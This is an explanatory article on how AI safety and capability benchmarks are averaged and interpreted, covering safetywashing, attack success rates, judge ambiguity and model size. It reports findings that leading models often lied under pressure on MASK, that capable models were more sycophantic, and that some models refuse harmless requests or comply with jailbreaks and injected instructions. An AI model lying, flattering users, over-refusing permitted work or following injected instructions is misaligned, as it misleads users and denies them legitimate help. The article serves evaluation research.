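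Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases their weights on how often each capability appears in real work in the field. In the finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, twice its share of the general index, and AA-Omniscience's questions on business knowledge count for 25%. An accountant can disagree with these weights, but they have a stated reason, unlike ChineseSimpleQA's one-quarter weight in the JT-Safe average.

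## What general capability, safety and trustworthiness averages measure

A category average can mislead, even if its weights are sensible and its settings are fully published, when its tests measure something other than what the label suggests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the quality it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a quality such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from people's answers. Evaluators of language models have the same problem with "reasoning" and "harmlessness".

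### How benchmark makers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522, and 29 experts made the final selection and answered a set of questions about each benchmark.

| What the benchmark's paper does | Share of benchmarks |
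|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares it with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) are for terms with no agreed meaning, and alignment benchmarks often have this problem. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

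Model scores allow a more direct check of what benchmarks measure. If two tests measure the same quality, they should rank models in a similar order (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of other qualities (*discriminant validity*). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, which they sorted into four capability concepts and seven safety concepts. They ran 53 models from 31 families with the same settings, at temperature 1 and without worked examples. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median and four whose results depended heavily on output format.

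### Why capability scores rise together

Capability tests easily pass the first check but mostly fail the second. Desai and colleagues found that a reasoning test often agrees with a knowledge test about as well as with another reasoning test, with summarisation the only exception to this pattern. The usual explanation is that larger models with more training data improve at almost everything.

Researchers often measure this overlap with *principal component analysis*. They standardise the scores on each test, as in the formula for standardised scores earlier, and then look for the weighted sum

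$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

that varies most between models. This sum is the first principal component. If all $k$ tests have the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the weights are equal and the component accounts for this share of the total variance:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Twelve unrelated tests would give a share of 8%, and twelve tests that ranked and spaced the models identically would give 100%. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used twelve capability tests, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, on 26 chat models. The mean correlation between tests was 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%. The actual share was 70.8%.

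*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result in a wider sample: one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten general benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The paper used factor analysis, which separates what tests share from what is specific to each one (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five tests. That paper also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, but it accepts correlations from as few as five models, so chance may have strongly affected this figure.

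The highest figure comes from the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, in which the first component explained 95.25% of the variance across 23 tasks and ten models. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single dimension, but the figure probably reflects differences in difficulty between the tasks. Their matrix has a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardised the columns, so the component measures how similar the models' profiles are across tasks. Under the common harness, GPT-5.4 scores 96% on CyberMetric and 5% on a CTI-Bench task about attack techniques, while the much weaker Primus-Merged scores 86% and 0%. Tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others, which would produce a dominant component even if the models were equally good overall.

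The audit's own scores support this reading. Across the ten models, scores on a true-or-false task from SECURE and the CTI-Bench task on types of weakness correlate at about −0.07. Correlations that low should be rare if one dimension accounted for 95% of the differences between models.

Even a properly calculated component may reflect model size, which may raise scores on different tests together, much as age raises both height and vocabulary among schoolchildren. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, and proposes a statistical model that treats size separately.

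The size of the component also depends on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues included both Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Mixtral 8x22B, which has about 280 times as many parameters. Almost all tests will rank that pair the same way, whatever they measure. A buyer choosing between three flagship models is comparing a much narrower range, where differences between test results matter more. The research therefore supports using a general capability average to tell strong models from weak ones, but gives much less support for ranking models a point or two apart or making separate claims about "reasoning" and "knowledge".

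### Averages of saturated tests

A test is *saturated* when the leading models all score close to the maximum. It then has little influence on the ranking, as with the safety category in the first JT-Safe table. If eight of a category's ten tests are saturated, the ranking depends almost entirely on the other two, and a 20-point lead on one of those becomes a 2-point lead in the average.

Individual safety tests can be saturated too. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares China Mobile's newer 35-billion-parameter model with four others on 21 safety tests (the paper's text gives the number as 20). On four of the tests, all five models score within one point of each other. Scores range from 99.75 to 100 on CValues, a Chinese test of values, and from 64.26 to 95.85 on Sweeval.

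The unweighted mean of the 21 safety scores, which the paper does not report, is 97.0 for JT-Safe-V2 and 90.1 for Qwen3-32B. Sweeval accounts for 1.5 points of that gap and CValues for 0.01.

### Five properties called safety

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that evaluators usually define safety as refusing harmful questions, although some newer work also considers whether the answer is helpful, for example by explaining the refusal. Suites with a broader definition add several other properties. A program that refuses every request would illustrate how different these properties are.

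| Property | What the test counts | Score of a program that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | 100% |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Attempts to get around the model's safeguards that fail | 100% |
| Bias | Depends on the test; often correct answers to questions about people | 0% if a refusal counts as wrong |
| Safety knowledge | Correct answers about risks, laws and safe practice | 0% |
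| Avoiding needless refusal | Harmless requests answered | 0% |

A *needless refusal*, which researchers also call over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The JT-Safe-V2 suite has no category for needless refusals. A program that refuses everything would get a mean of 81 across the suite's 21 tests if refusals counted as safe on the 17 tests of core values, harmful content and adversarial robustness, and as wrong on the other four. Averaging the suite's six categories instead would give it 50.

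Desai and colleagues found the same tension in real models, where those that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on avoiding needless refusal. They also tested whether one ability value per model could predict its results on two benchmarks as well as two separate values could. They measured prediction accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using two values improved accuracy by only 0.011 for pairs of reasoning and knowledge tests, but by 0.062 for pairs of refusal and over-refusal tests, the largest gain for any pairing of concepts. Averaging refusal and over-refusal scores could give the same result to a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little.

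A scoring rule can also reward excessive caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has precision $\pi$ and recall 1, so

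$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, even though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. The constant answer scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

They also compared rankings of 18 models on R-Judge and two tests of models acting as agents, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. InjecAgent measures resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, the second worst on InjecAgent, and the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a model can rank as safe because it is incapable of completing the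 task.

With only seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, because safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with recognizing safe records on R-Judge. With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Any claim about how safety tests relate calls for caution if it is based on only a handful of models.

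### When attack success rates are comparable

Evaluators usually report resistance to adversarial prompts as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful help the prompt was designed to obtain. Two such rates are comparable only if the evaluators used the same requests, number of attempts and judge.

A list of blatantly harmful requests will produce a lower success rate than a list of borderline ones, because blatant requests are much easier to recognise as harmful. The number of attempts also matters if one success is enough to count, as under pass@5. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the rate is 5% with one attempt per request and about 40% with ten. Real attempts aren't independent, so a reader can't use this calculation to convert one published rate into another.

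The judge determines which answers count as harmful help. Some benchmarks, such as SORRY-Bench, come with their own judge, while some evaluators use general-purpose safety judges such as Meta's LlamaGuard or IBM's Granite Guardian. Even with the same judge, the attack success rate depends on how the evaluator counts unclear answers. Out of 1,000 answers, a judge might label 30 harmful, 870 safe and 100 neither, an ambiguity rate of 10%. The attack success rate is then 3% if the unclear answers count as safe, 13% if they count as harmful, and 3.3% if the evaluator drops them.

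Success rates also depend on how evaluators count invalid outputs. Wang and colleagues calculated success rates on InjecAgent only from valid outputs, which made up between 38.7% and 100% of the total, depending on the model. If only 38.7% of a model's outputs are valid, a 10% success rate among them could mean a rate across all tests of about 4%, if every invalid output counts as a failure, or up to 65%, if every one counts as a success. They therefore also calculated both bounds for each model.

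Wang and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 a safety score of 0.61 on AgentHarm, while the JT-Safe-V2 paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 90.00. Readers can't tell from the benchmark's name whether the later version is much safer or the two groups scored the benchmark differently, for example by counting refusals instead of completed steps.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* means presenting a general capability gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues introduced a way to check for it in 2024. They gave each of their 26 chat models a capability score, which was its position on the first principal component of the twelve capability tests. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety test.

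| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising common moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
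| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

ETHICS is as closely related to general capability as the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, are to each other. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between those sections. The sycophancy test had the opposite problem, with more capable models more likely to repeat what the user wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while tests of behaviour often don't, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

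The study counts correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.7, and the interval is wider if related models behave alike. The data are enough to distinguish the correlation for ETHICS from the one for sycophancy, but not to show with confidence whether the correlation for Discrim-Eval is above or below 0.40.

A safety test whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still be useful. A model that understands requests better may be safer, and a buyer has no reason to care whether that safety came from special training or from size. The correlation matters when a developer claims to have done more for safety than make the model more capable. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

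Later studies support the main finding for some tests and limit it for others. Desai and colleagues found that a single ability value predicted results on ethics and capability tests together almost as well as it predicted results on pairs of capability tests. Their main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. But more capable models tended to do worse on the study's tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour.

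*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between MMLU and R-Judge was 0.71 when R-Judge was scored by balanced accuracy, but 0.16 when it was scored by specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe. Safety therefore has no single relation to capability, and an average over such tests combines scores that rise with model size and scores that fall.

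Many developers use BBQ as their only bias test. One question of this type describes two people who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agrees more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In the JT-Safe-V2 table, BBQ is the only test in the "Bias & Fairness" category, and all five models score between 94.3 and 94.9, so the category is a poor basis for comparing their biases.

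### Weak categories behind a good mean

Category scores of 99, 99, 99 and 60 have a mean of 89.25, and so do scores of 90, 90, 89 and 88. The first model might fail two in five requests in one area, perhaps the one that matters most to a particular buyer, while the second has no serious weakness. The lowest category score, 60 for the first model and 88 for the second, shows this difference.

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in tests for severe risks. No model led every category, and some of the highest-ranked models failed badly in one. Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, came last on manipulation. The JT-Safe-V2 table has a milder example: Qwen3.5-35B averages 94.3 over the 21 tests but scores 69.61 on RagTruth, which checks whether a model's answers stay faithful to the documents it was given.

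### What trustworthiness includes

Trustworthiness varies the most in meaning of the three labels. DecodingTrust, a 2023 suite, and TrustLLM, from 2024, use it for a broad collection of properties, while China Mobile's two papers use it for something much narrower.

| Suite | What counts as trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| DecodingTrust (2023) | Toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, machine ethics, and robustness to adversarial text, unfamiliar inputs and misleading examples |
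| TrustLLM (2024) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics |
| JT-Safe (2025) | Factual questions in Chinese |
| JT-Safe-V2 (2026) | Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and staying faithful to documents (RagTruth) |

The first JT-Safe table measures only factual accuracy, which is not a category in DecodingTrust. TrustLLM classifies safety as one part of trustworthiness, and JT-Safe-V2 does the reverse.

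Counting trustworthiness tests as safety tests can change a safety ranking. Across all 21 tests in the JT-Safe-V2 table, Qwen3-235B averages 95.4 and Qwen3.5-35B averages 94.3. Without the two trustworthiness tests, their averages are 96.3 and 96.4, so the order reverses, though the two are practically tied.

The change of tests between the two papers has a larger effect. On the new trustworthiness tests, JT-Safe-V2 and Qwen3-235B both average about 87. (JT-Safe-V2 has the highest TruthfulQA score according to the text, but in the table its 81.57 is below Qwen3-235B's 81.88.) ChineseSimpleQA, the only trustworthiness test in 2025, now appears only in an experiment on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). JT-Safe-V2's best score in that experiment is 50.46, compared with 82.60 for Qwen3-235B.

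Two models that look equally trustworthy would therefore be about 32 points apart under the old definition. The scores from the experiment may not exactly match those of the released models, though Qwen3-235B's score is close to its 81.08 in the first JT-Safe table. TruthfulQA and RagTruth are reasonable tests of reliability, and a developer may have good reasons to replace an old test. But a reader who compared the trustworthiness columns of the two papers would see JT-Safe's score rise from 69.80 to 87 and could easily mistake this for an improvement in the same quality.

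### Factual accuracy and honesty

Several of these tests measure whether a model's statements are true, which is different from whether the model is honest. Ren and colleagues quote earlier work that defines a truthful statement as one that matches the world and an honest statement as one that matches what the system itself "believes". A model with an outdated fact in its training data can therefore be honest and wrong. If a model gives the right date when asked neutrally but a false one when its instructions reward that answer, it has the knowledge but isn't being honest.

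TruthfulQA can't distinguish lies from mistakes because it compares answers only with the facts. Models that know more give more true answers, which helps explain why TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, was built to make this distinction. It asks neutral questions to establish what the model normally answers, then uses a second prompt to pressure it to say something else about the same fact. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing the two answers measures honesty. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest, and many leading models often lied under pressure.

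The method needs a stable neutral answer. "Belief" here means only consistent answers, so a model that answers differently each time has no belief for a lie to contradict. The test doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

Measures of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, can also reflect accuracy itself. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Their Brier scores, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score across chat models, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error directly. A trustworthiness average that includes Brier scores would therefore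 mostly reward accuracy again.

### The case for category averages

Averages still have advantages. Any single test covers only part of a subject, and its format, a scoring error or overlap with the training data can make a model's score unusually high or low. Averaging several tests limits the effect of each such problem. Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures of the same concept can be useful when no single one is adequate. Most readers also can't compare 21 columns, and without an official summary they will probably pick one or two themselves.

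How much noise an average removes depends on whether the tests have independent errors. If each of $n$ tests has a standard error $\sigma$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the mean is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The average of four tests, each with a standard error of 3 points, has a standard error of 1.5 points if the errors are independent and 2.4 if their correlation is 0.5. Tests that share a judge model probably have correlated errors. Desai and colleagues found that scoring format was a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks agreed than the concept they were supposed to measure. Benchmarks scored by a judge model agreed especially well with one another. A safety average made up entirely of judge-scored tests may therefore be less precise than the number of tests suggests, and may partly measure a style of answer that judge models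 score highly.

Averaging to remove noise also assumes that the tests measure the same thing, which is roughly true of general capability. A safety average is better compared to a composite such as the Apgar score, an example from Desai and colleagues. Doctors and midwives score a newborn baby by adding up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These signs don't have to rise and fall together, because the score summarises the baby's condition rather than estimating one hidden quality. Weak correlations between refusal, bias and privacy therefore don't invalidate a safety score of this kind.

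A composite score needs a fixed list of parts and a reason for each part's weight. An Apgar score, for example, always combines the same five signs, and the hospital staff who add them up can see which sign was low. Safety and trustworthiness averages have no agreed list of tests, so they are comparable only between models evaluated on the same tests, and readers need the individual scores to find out where a model is weak.

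## How to compare small models with large ones

Two models' scores on the same safety test can mean different things even when the settings are the same. A large model usually answers a harmful request with either a clear refusal or clear help. A very small model may produce off-topic or nonsensical text, which the scoring rule also has to cover.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (not the paper by Vaghasiya and colleagues with the same main title), Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five test suites, always at temperature 0. Judge models marked 715,312 answers to harmful requests from four of the suites. The fifth, BBQ, is the multiple-choice bias test and needs no judge.

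| Suite | Prompts per model | Content | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | A wide range of unsafe requests | MD-Judge |
| AirBench 2024 | 5,694 | Requests that conflict with regulations or company policies | GPT-4o |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests of four kinds | GPT-4o |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | Short, obviously unsafe requests | GPT-4o |
| BBQ | 1,000 | Questions that invite stereotyped answers | None |

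### What a score of 0.5 means

The judge gives 0 to a harmful answer, 1 to a safe one, and 0.5 to anything in between. In HarmBench, 0.5 means the answer neither complies with the request nor explicitly refuses it, while in Simple Safety Tests it means the answer might be unsafe. Gibberish and half-useful advice can therefore get the same score.

A model's safety score is the mean of these labels. If $s$ is the share of safe answers and $a$ is the ambiguity rate, the mean is $s + a/2$. Suppose model A gives 40% safe, 10% harmful and 50% ambiguous answers, and model B gives 60%, 30% and 10%.

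| Treatment of ambiguous answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as half safe | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Count as harmful | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Count as safe | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Exclude | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The models tie under the usual rule, B wins under the second, and A wins under the other two. More generally, if an ambiguous answer is worth $w$ points, the score is $s + wa$, and the two models tie when

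$$w = \frac{s_B - s_A}{a_A - a_B}$$

If this value lies between 0 and 1, the order of the models depends on how much credit an ambiguous answer gets. A reader who has all three shares can also check whether one model has more safe answers and fewer harmful ones than the other. If so, that model ranks higher under every rule in the table.

Real models show the same reversal. On HarmBench, GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, gave 13% safe, 1% harmful and 86% ambiguous answers. SmolLM2-1.7B gave 20% safe, 36% harmful and 44% ambiguous answers. GPT-2 Small scores higher under the usual rule (0.56 to 0.42) and when ambiguous answers count as safe (0.99 to 0.64), but SmolLM2 scores higher when they count as harmful (0.20 to 0.13). Few people would call GPT-2 Small well behaved on this evidence, because the judge could not classify most of its answers.

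### How much ambiguity changes rankings

Shaik and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each judge the same answers from 16 of the models on two suites. They also ranked the models under several ways of scoring ambiguous answers, including partial credit of 0.25 and 0.75. The last two rows below give the average distance between a model's best and worst rank.

| Measure | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
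|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity rate, GPT-4o | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguity rate, Llama 3.1 | 47% | 3% |
| Both judges give the same label | 75% | 81% |
| One says harmful, the other safe | 4% | 11% |
| Range of ranks, GPT-4o | 7.4 places | 0.8 places |
| Range of ranks, Llama 3.1 | 4.5 places | 1.2 places |

A shift of seven places among 16 models can move one from near the top to the middle. Rankings on Simple Safety Tests hardly moved because few answers were ambiguous, although the judges contradicted each other outright more often there. When few answers are ambiguous, the averaging rule matters less, but the labels may still be wrong. On HarmBench, the Llama judge labeled 16% of answers harmful, compared with 7% for GPT-4o.

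The overall figures include models that few buyers would consider. The six old base models, from the GPT-2 and OPT families, had average ambiguity rates of 79% on HarmBench and 68% on AirBench. For the 12 models the paper labels "IT" (instruction-tuned), the averages were 36% and 21%. Qwen 2.5-1.5B had rates of only 10% and 7%. The problem is therefore much smaller for current instruction-tuned models, though 36% is still enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

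Across all 26 models, the ambiguity rate had a correlation of −0.49 with instruction tuning and −0.27 with the number of parameters. The correlation with parameters was not statistically significant, but with so few models its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.1, so a fairly strong link with size is still possible. The results also don't show that instruction tuning matters more than size. The study tested 13 model characteristics, which increases the chance of finding a significant one by luck.

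There is better evidence that ambiguity reflects poor answers. Ambiguous labels were more common when the text was less predictable, less coherent or less related to the prompt. Statistical models trained on such features predicted which answers a judge would label ambiguous, even for six language models not included in their training data. Their balanced accuracy was 80% on AirBench and 83% on HarmBench, where guessing would give 50%. Published AirBench results for models with at least 7 billion parameters also show much less ambiguity.

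No person checked the labels, so nobody knows how many ambiguous answers were harmless nonsense and how many gave partial help. The explanation for the ambiguity depends partly on that split, but the instability of the rankings follows from the arithmetic either way.

The SALAD-Bench results need more caution. Its judge gives a probability that an answer is unsafe. Shaik and colleagues converted these probabilities into three labels using thresholds calculated separately for each model, so the same probability could count as harmful for one model and ambiguous for another. Because the method always creates a middle group, some of the ambiguity may come from the conversion.

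They recommend publishing the ambiguity rate next to the mean, along with an adjusted score:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S_{\text{raw}}(1-a)$$

In the example above, A gets an adjusted score of 0.325 and B gets 0.585. The adjustment lowers the scores of models whose means come largely from ambiguous answers, but the adjusted score can also rise when answers become more harmful. If 20 percentage points of A's answers changed from ambiguous to harmful, its raw score would fall to 0.55 while its adjusted score rose to 0.385. The three original shares are more useful than either score. Shaik and colleagues call the adjusted score a diagnostic and don't present it as a measure of how safe a model is.

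### Format failures that look like bias or harm

On BBQ, Shaik and colleagues let each model produce a single token, which had to be the letter of an option. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, often began with a word such as "Okay" and scored close to zero. Low accuracy on BBQ counts as a sign of bias, so a table would show this model as the most biased of the 26.

The model's score is too low for bias or ignorance to explain. Guessing among three options would earn about 33%. A model that always chose the stereotyped person would still score 25% if half the questions had no answer in the text and the stereotype happened to be correct in half of the rest. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that what appears to be the same model solves more than a quarter of the problems on AIME 2024, so it can presumably choose a letter when it has room to do so.

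The same model also had the highest ambiguity rate on HarmBench, 92%. Responses there were limited to 512 tokens, and the model's reasoning may have used them all before it reached a refusal or an answer. The paper doesn't test this explanation. It also mentions chat templates only for SALAD-Bench, so readers can't tell whether the instruction-tuned models received prompts in their usual format in the other suites.

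Sometimes a model answers properly and the scoring software fails to recognize it. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) searched for 24 refusal phrases, such as "I can't", near the start of each answer and counted every answer without one as a successful attack. After further training on legal texts, Llama 3.2 1B often wrote its refusals with curly apostrophes, but the software searched for straight ones. The measured attack success rate was 70.2%, and it fell to 10.2% when Paramkusham converted the apostrophes in the same answers. The first version of the paper reported a collapse in safety, and the revised version still includes that conclusion after the corrected one.

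Searching for refusals also counts an incompetent answer as harmful. Both studies tested three of the same models on HarmBench, but Paramkusham used 200 of its requests and Shaik and colleagues used 400.

| Model | No refusal phrase found | Judged harmful | Judged ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 100% | 38% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 1% | 26% |

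The first two columns are nearly equal for the models that normally refuse. For TinyLlama they differ by 62 points, probably because many of its answers neither refused nor gave usable help. A reader who compared TinyLlama's 100% with a large model's judge-scored attack success rate would greatly overestimate the difference in harmful answers.

### Whether smaller models are less safe

Studies disagree about how model size relates to safety. In the *DeepSight* tests of severe risks, Zhang and colleagues found that four open models with up to 30 billion parameters did worse on average than five larger ones on three tests of honesty and deception. The table gives the averages, recalculated from the individual scores, and shows how the gap depends on the way the models are grouped.

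| Group or comparison | MASK | DeceptionBench | BeHonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 billion parameters | 40.4 | 66.5 | 55.6 |
| More than 30 billion | 47.2 | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| Gap | 6.8 | 13.6 | 10.3 |
| Gap without Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Gap with GLM-4.5-Air in the small group | 6.5 | 20.4 | 7.3 |

Kimi K2 Thinking alone accounts for more than half of the gap on MASK. The last row moves GLM-4.5-Air because it uses only about 12 billion of its more than 100 billion parameters for each token, which is fewer than two of the "small" models use. Size doesn't predict the order within the small group either. InternLM3-8B, the smallest, has the best BeHonest score of the four and also scores higher than the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

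The gap on BeHonest remains after both changes, so it is the strongest of the three results. However, the models still differ in developer and training, and the paper gives no generation settings for these tests. Zhang and colleagues report a similar gap between "Flash" models, which are built for speed, and other closed models. But the Flash models come from Google and ByteDance and the others from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the gap could be due to size, developer, or both.

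Larger models also did better in *MobileAIBench* (Murthy, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models for phones. Across its six trust and safety tests, the three models with about 7 billion parameters averaged 71%, and the four with 1 to 3 billion averaged 56%. On a test of protecting private information, two of the small models, Phi-2 and TinyLlama, declined 2% and 53% of the requests, while the other five models declined at least 99%. Without that test, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 11. But on a test of refusing harmful questions, Gemma 2B scored 83% and the larger Mistral 7B scored 59%.

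In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found the opposite pattern in one family of models. They generated new adversarial prompts from records of real AI incidents. On these prompts, Gemma-3's safety score fell from 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version to 85.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version. An existing leaderboard, where most models scored near the maximum, showed a gap of only 1.1 points. The method favours prompts on which models disagree, which tends to widen gaps, so the gap in ordinary use is probably smaller than 8.3 points.

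The scoring may also explain the small model's lead. Deniz and colleagues count each answer as either acceptable or unacceptable, with no category for ambiguous ones. On HarmBench, Shaik and colleagues found that 40% of Gemma 3 1B's answers were ambiguous and only 1% harmful. If a pass-or-fail judge accepts answers that are merely unhelpful, a less capable model gains an advantage.

The GPT-2 family, whose models never had safety training, shows how this can happen on AirBench.

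| Model | Parameters | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 7% | 69% | 24% | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 14% | 64% | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 23% | 62% | 15% | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 25% | 58% | 17% | 0.46 |

The smallest model has the best score, most likely because it is the least able to write a useful harmful answer. That makes it safe in the sense that nobody gets dangerous help from it, but a buyer would be wrong to take the score as a sign of good judgement.

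*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.11) between a model's size and how often attempts at misuse succeeded. Larger models resisted simple attempts better, but most of that advantage disappeared with more sophisticated ones. The paper's explanation is that models with better reading comprehension also understand complicated harmful requests better.

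Earlier work was just as mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) cites two studies in which larger models were not always more trustworthy or harmless. It cites others in which larger models made up fewer facts or handled altered questions better. It also reports that larger Llama models generally did better on the self-knowledge and consistency parts of BeHonest, which agrees with the *DeepSight* result.

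Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies are set side by side.

| Study | Models compared | Property tested | Known settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 30 billion parameters against more | Honesty and deception | None for these tests | Larger models better |
| Murthy and colleagues | 1 to 3 billion against about 7 billion | Six trust and safety tests | Three levels of compression, GPT-4o as judge | Larger models usually better |
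| Shaik and colleagues | 124 million to 4 billion | Refusal, and bias on BBQ | Temperature 0, 1 to 512 output tokens | No consistent trend |
| Deniz and colleagues | Gemma-3, 1 billion to 27 billion | Refusal of new adversarial prompts | Fixed temperature, pass-or-fail scoring | Smaller models better |

Gemma-3 27B is a small model in the first study and the large one in the last. The two studies also measure different properties, so a larger model could be more honest and still refuse fewer harmful requests. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that small models are safer or less safe than large ones.

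Models from the same family aren't necessarily interchangeable. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) asks whether a company that has validated a large model can replace it with a smaller one from the same family, and answers no. The company would have to test the smaller model too.

### Identical settings or settings tuned to each model

Testing models under the same settings removes differences in procedure, but those settings can still favour one model over another. For example, an output limit of one token suits a model that answers immediately but gives a model that reasons first almost no chance of passing.

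*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) supports using identical settings. It reports that small changes to the prompt for every model, such as removing the subject's name or ending with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly changed the ranking, with the rank correlation staying above 0.9.

The case for tuning is strongest when the common prompt works poorly for small models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared HELM's standard prompts with more structured ones, using six models. With the best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The smaller open models gained the most, while o3 Mini, a reasoning model, gained little. A simple common prompt can make the gap between small and large models look wider than a careful user would find it.

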